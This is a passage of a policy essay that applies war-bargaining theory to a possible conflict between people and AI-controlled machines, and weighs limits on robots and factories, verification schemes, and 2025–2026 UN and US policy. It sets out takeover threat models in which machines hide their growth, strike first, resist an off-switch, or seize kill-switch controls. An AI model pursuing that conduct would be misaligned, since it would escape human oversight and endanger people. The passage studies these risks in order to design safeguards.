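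Among states, nuclear weapons should also make a rival's lead in production less frightening. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND essay collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities is dangerous to invade, however many AI-controlled drones the invader has. Even very good missile defenses wouldn't make the invader safe, because its enemy could smuggle bombs in.

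Faster science might weaken this protection. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 undersea sensing is improving ten times as fast because of AI. By 2040, navies might be able to find submarines that must stay hidden to work as a deterrent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. They might attack because they feared such a breakthrough, even if it was never going to happen.

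### Why both sides might choose a wasteful war

War destroys lives and property, so two sides can usually find a settlement that would leave both better off than fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell asks why they sometimes fight anyway in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). In his simplest model, which builds on Fearon's work from 1995, two states divide a territory worth 1. One would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. Fighting is worth p(1 − d) to that state and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the other. If their chances are equal and war would destroy a fifth of the value, each can expect 0.4 from fighting, which is less than the 0.5 each would get by splitting the territory evenly.

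The two sides may still fight if they disagree about who would win, and each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Powell thinks this explains why many wars start better than why some last for years, since by then each side knows the other well. It also explains the start of some wars poorly. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted.

The other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. If one side is growing stronger, it can promise to be generous later, but it will have little reason to keep that promise once it is strong. The weakening side may then start a preventive war, fighting now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later.

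In Powell's model, the weakening side attacks if the shift in power is larger than what both sides would save by avoiding war. When both care enough about the future, the condition is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in the weakening side's chance of winning. If war destroys a fifth of the value, a fall of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war destroys half the value or more, no fall is large enough.

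An advantage to whoever attacks first can have the same effect, because a side that waits gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Suppose two equally strong sides would each have a 65 per cent chance of winning if they struck first. If war destroys a fifth of the territory's value, each side can expect 52 per cent of the original value from attacking first, and no division of the territory can give both that much. The crowded oceans Gubrud describes would create this kind of danger even if neither side was growing faster than the other.

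### A worked example

Suppose that people and machines have 1 unit of resources to divide now and another unit later. Whoever wins a war now gets both units. Each side loses 0.1 units from fighting for every period that remains, so people would lose 0.2 units in a war now. If people have a 0.9 chance of winning, the war is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.6 units to them.

In peace, the machines can give people at most the whole unit now. People's later share depends on how strong they are by then. If their chance of winning has fallen to 0.3, the machines could expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and won't accept less. That leaves people 0.4, so peace is worth at most 1.4 to them, which is less than they expect from attacking now, and they attack. If their chance falls only to 0.6, the machines will accept 0.3. Peace is then worth up to 1.7 to people, and the two sides can settle. People attack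 now if their later chance of winning would be below 0.5.

When people attack, both sides end up with less than they could have had. A war now is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.2 = 0 to the machines, so they would willingly promise people 1.7 of the 2 units and keep 0.3. But people would have no reason to believe the promise, because the machines could expect twice as much by fighting later.

A limit that kept people's later chance of winning at 0.6 would therefore also benefit the machines, which would get up to 0.4 instead of nothing. This is the best reason to think that a weak but growing machine side might accept limits on its growth.

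The speed of the shift also matters. With a third unit and a third period, a war now is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.3 = 2.4 to people. If their chance of winning drops to 0.3 after the first period and stays there, peace is worth at most 1.8. If it drops to 0.6 and then to 0.3, peace is worth up to 2.4, and people no longer gain by attacking. The slower decline lets them collect more before they become weak.

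Merely postponing a sudden drop doesn't help in the same way. If a ten-year agreement keeps people's chance at 0.9 and everyone expects that chance to fall to 0.3 when the agreement ends, people will face the original choice in ten years unless they use the time to make the drop smaller.

The example treats a 10 per cent chance of defeat as an ordinary loss. Leaders who thought defeat meant extinction might accept a shrinking share of the world to avoid that risk, but only if they expected the machines to let people live.

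### Machines as the rising power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to people and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. He thinks war between them would be unusually likely, partly because neither side could easily judge who would win. They would have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to use an AI system's test scores to estimate its chance of winning a battle. Leaders who assumed that AI would always obey might put their chance of victory at 100 per cent and see no reason to negotiate.

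Goldstein also expects AI's power to grow in sudden jumps, because models sometimes gain abilities unexpectedly and AI can help improve AI. Production grows more gradually, but it could suddenly stop depending on people. Once machines could do the last essential job, people could no longer halt production by refusing to work, and their chance of winning might fall sharply even though the number of robots hadn't changed. People who saw this coming would have a reason to attack just before machines reached that point.

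The machines would grow stronger by waiting, so they would have reason to delay fighting and hide their growth. But if they thought people had discovered it and were about to attack, they might strike first to avoid fighting on worse terms. Secrecy would add to the danger, because people who couldn't see the machines' real strength might attack a population that posed no threat.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch, which would weaken the machines, and a right to self-improvement, which would strengthen them. He sees no obvious compromise on either. Powell describes a more hopeful result from a model that Fearon published in 1996, in which two states bargain over territory that helps its owner win wars. If each concession shifts power only slightly, the weakening side gives way a little at a time and the states never fight. War becomes possible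 when a single concession shifts power sharply, as giving up a mountain pass might.

Like the mountain pass, an off-switch can't be divided, because the machines either have one or don't. A limit on factories should be easier to negotiate because it could change by a few per cent a year. But a series of small concessions can still leave people with almost nothing, so an agreement that avoids war isn't necessarily good for them.

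Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it had begun. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's civilians because both sides have civilians. Machines might have nothing like civilians to protect, and many of their data centers might be in human cities.

To address these causes, he recommends better measurement of what AI can do, war games, and limits on how fast it improves. To help keep a war limited, people could give AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, or publish a list matching each human city with a group of AI computers that people would destroy in retaliation. He also suggests trading with AI systems, giving them property rights, and including them in democratic institutions.

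Trade looks the most useful of the political remedies, because it makes war more costly. If the cost of war in the example doubled to 0.2 per period, a war now would be worth 1.4 to people. The machines would also accept less later, so peace would be worth up to 1.5 to people even if their chance of winning fell to 0.3. But trade would restrain the machines only while they needed something from people, and a machine industry with full closure would need nothing from them.

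A separate territory for the machines could make the danger worse. Its border would be easy to recognize, but behind it the machines could build a complete industry without human workers who might go on strike or report what they saw. Goldstein bases the case for democracy as a remedy on the finding that democracies almost never fight one another, but voters in those democracies couldn't copy themselves in minutes, as the machines might.

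### Which limits would change the outcome?

Governments and companies could agree on limits before there was any hostile machine side to negotiate with. A peacetime rule wouldn't bind machines already at war, but it would affect what they had on the first day and what people were able to do. In the table, the growth margin is again the gap between the two sides' growth rates.

| Limit | What it changes | Main weakness |
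|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of robots | Starting stock | Large factories could exceed it quickly |
| Cap on factory capacity | Ceiling on yearly output while the cap holds | The doubling time stays the same after a breach |
| Essential parts that only people supply | Closure | Stockpiles and substitutes |
| Separate control of groups of machines | Starting stock, because fewer machines turn hostile | A fault that all the groups share |
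| Factories and forces reserved for human control | Growth margin | Cost, and hostile AI inside the reserve |

A cap on the number of robots is the simplest limit, but how safe it makes people depends on how fast the machines can multiply. In the slower war modeled earlier, where each fighter destroys one opponent a year, a million machines that doubled every year could defeat at most about 1.4 million equally effective fighters with no factories. If the machines doubled every month, they could defeat more than 8 million.

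The cap would also need a limit on factory capacity. If existing plants could make 200 million robots a year, a machine side that seized them could go from 1 million robots to 164 million in about ten months without building another factory. At 50 million a year, the same growth would take a little over three years. Limiting the machine tools and construction equipment that build new factories would slow growth further, but would also restrict much of the ordinary economy.

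A limit that left production of one essential part to humans would allow a much larger peacetime industry. If the machines had six months' supply of the part and doubled every year, their numbers would grow by about 41 per cent before the supply ran out. But firms would have a strong commercial reason to automate production of the part, so the limit would need enforcement even in peacetime.

Permission to operate may be harder to stockpile than a physical part. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage discusses AI chips that somebody could switch off remotely if their owner broke an agreement, and warns that such a system would need careful design to protect privacy and security. A similar system could require robots' chips to receive regular approval from people, so even robots already built would stop without it. But a hostile AI that stole the controls could switch off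 the human side's machines.

Putting groups of machines under separate control would help only if the groups could fail independently. Suppose there are ten equal groups and each has a 10 per cent chance of turning hostile. If they are independent, the chance that more than half turn hostile is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run on software with the same hidden fault, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

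Human-controlled reserves are the only limit in the table that would let the human side grow during the war. They could include factories with simpler software, stores of parts, and weapons that no AI can operate. But their cost could be a reason to fight. Powell also analyzes this problem, in which a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the two-period example, if people kept both units but spent more than 0.2 of each on reserves, they would be left with less than the 1.6 they could expect from war.

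No single limit is enough. Caps give people time to respond, but people also need reserves to respond with. Making the machines depend on parts that only people supply protects both the caps and the reserves, because it makes it harder for the machines to expand before people respond.

### How much warning would a cap give?

Based on Quinlivan's ratios for past occupations, controlling the world's population would take an estimated 18 million to 164 million machines. A force capped at 1 million machines would have to double about 7.4 times to reach 164 million.

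| Doubling time | From 1 million to 18 million | From 1 million to 164 million |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 8.3 years | 14.7 years |
| One year | 4.2 years | 7.4 years |
| Four months | 1.4 years | 2.5 years |
| One month | 4.2 months | 7.4 months |

These times run from the start of the breach. If people take a year to discover it and another year to agree on a response, a population that doubles every year will still need more than five years to reach 164 million, so they could build new factories. A population that doubles every month will pass 164 million before people discover the breach, and they would have to rely on whatever they already had.

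Inspectors don't need to find every robot. If the number of robots doubles each year, missing 100,000 of them shortens the warning time by only about seven weeks. If inspectors miss 10 million, the machines start with 11 million and the warning time falls from 7.4 years to 3.9, but a stock that large is also harder to hide.

The agreement would have to define a robot. A cap of 1 million humanoids wouldn't restrict anyone yet, because they are still so rare, but it would encourage firms to build robots in other shapes. If the cap also counted drones and robot vacuum cleaners, it would be far too low from the start, because the world already makes tens of millions of them a year.

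### Would some country always refuse?

Binder doubts that governments could stop an automated economy from growing. If one American state banned the robots, investors would build them in another. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the technology. He expects that some country would eventually allow it, because doing so could make that country vastly richer within a few years.

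Other countries would have some time to respond if one began expanding rapidly. Suppose a country with 1 per cent of the world's industry starts doubling it every year while everyone else stands still. It would need 6.6 years to match the rest of the world combined. If the others started growing equally fast after three years, its industry would stay at about a twelfth the size of theirs. But if the agreement was meant to prevent a machine takeover, this response is flawed, because to stay ahead the others would have to build the huge machine industry they had all agreed to avoid.

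Penalties that stop the violator from growing would be better. Brundage suggests starting with cutting off advanced chips and imposing tariffs, and escalating in extreme cases to threatening military action. Governments would state in advance what would trigger each step. A handful of firms make the best chips, so cutting off a violator could work for now if the countries that host those firms agreed. If one of those countries were the violator, it could be much harder to punish.

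Governments would also have to detect the breach. Gubrud argued that countries could verify a promise not to mass-produce weapons, or the facilities to make them, if they let one another monitor their territory. He thought they should set this up while relations were good, because a country in a serious crisis might withdraw. Brundage makes a similar point about AI, noting that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation. He suggests accounting for how countries use their most advanced chips, so that little computing power remains unexplained.

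Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are more pessimistic about AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's other weapons, but to check how a country uses an AI system, they might need to see software and data that could reveal military and commercial secrets. Civilian and military AI systems can also be nearly identical. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

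Robot factories are easier to monitor than software because they occupy large buildings and need steel, parts and electricity. Telling a civilian robot from a military one is much harder, since a machine that carries boxes today might guard prisoners after a software update. An agreement could avoid that problem by counting every capable robot, but this would limit the civilian economy. A limit on military robots alone would restrict the economy much less but would be easier to evade.

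To reduce this conflict, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading AI countries and companies could form a cartel and require military systems to use different hardware from civilian ones or carry a detectable marker. Design choices have made weapons easier to recognize before. By the 1970s, the United States had put its long-range missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground, so the two no longer looked alike from outside. Such markings could help limit an arms race between governments, but they would offer little protection against a hostile AI that could reprogram civilian robots.

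### What governments had done by late 2026

Diplomats have concentrated on lethal autonomous weapons, which use sensors instead of human decisions to choose and attack targets. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that 152 countries voted for the first United Nations General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2023, and 166 voted for the second a year later. In October 2026, 163 states supported negotiating an agreement, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

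The negotiations have produced much less. On 21 November 2026, members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two more years working out a possible agreement. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A group of government experts will recommend whether any agreement should be binding.

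The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Even a strong treaty of this kind might do little about mass production. It would limit what the weapons could do, but a country could still build factories capable of making millions of robots.

Governments have also disagreed about keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the systems that command them, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against.

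American policy on robot supply chains aims to increase domestic production. In August 2026, President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 per cent on imported drones and their parts. Mondaq's *President Trump Sets New Drone Section 232 Tariffs* (2026) reports that companies building drone factories in the United States can import equipment tariff-free during construction.

In October, Trump declared that imports of robots and industrial machinery threatened national security. He imposed no tariffs but ordered trade talks, with a report due around 26 April 2027. The Commerce Department had found that the United States makes less of this equipment than it uses and leaves some of its production capacity idle, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics* (2026). One of the government's concerns was that arms makers need robots and machinery to increase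 production quickly, as The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026) reports.

One American rule could help keep robots under separate control. Since 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission has refused to authorize new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) notes that models approved earlier can stay on sale and that the Department of War can grant exceptions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says imported robotics pose national security risks* (2026), the commission warned that hostile actors might take over such robots remotely. Buying from several countries makes it less likely that one manufacturer's fault would affect every robot, though it doesn't guarantee independent software.

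Countries that depend on one another for chips, magnets and robot joints can stop the factories of a country that breaks agreed limits by withholding parts. The drive for domestic production could weaken this safeguard. If each country builds its own complete supply chain, withholding parts would no longer stop a violator, and a machine side that captured a single country would have fewer imports to replace before its industry could reproduce itself.
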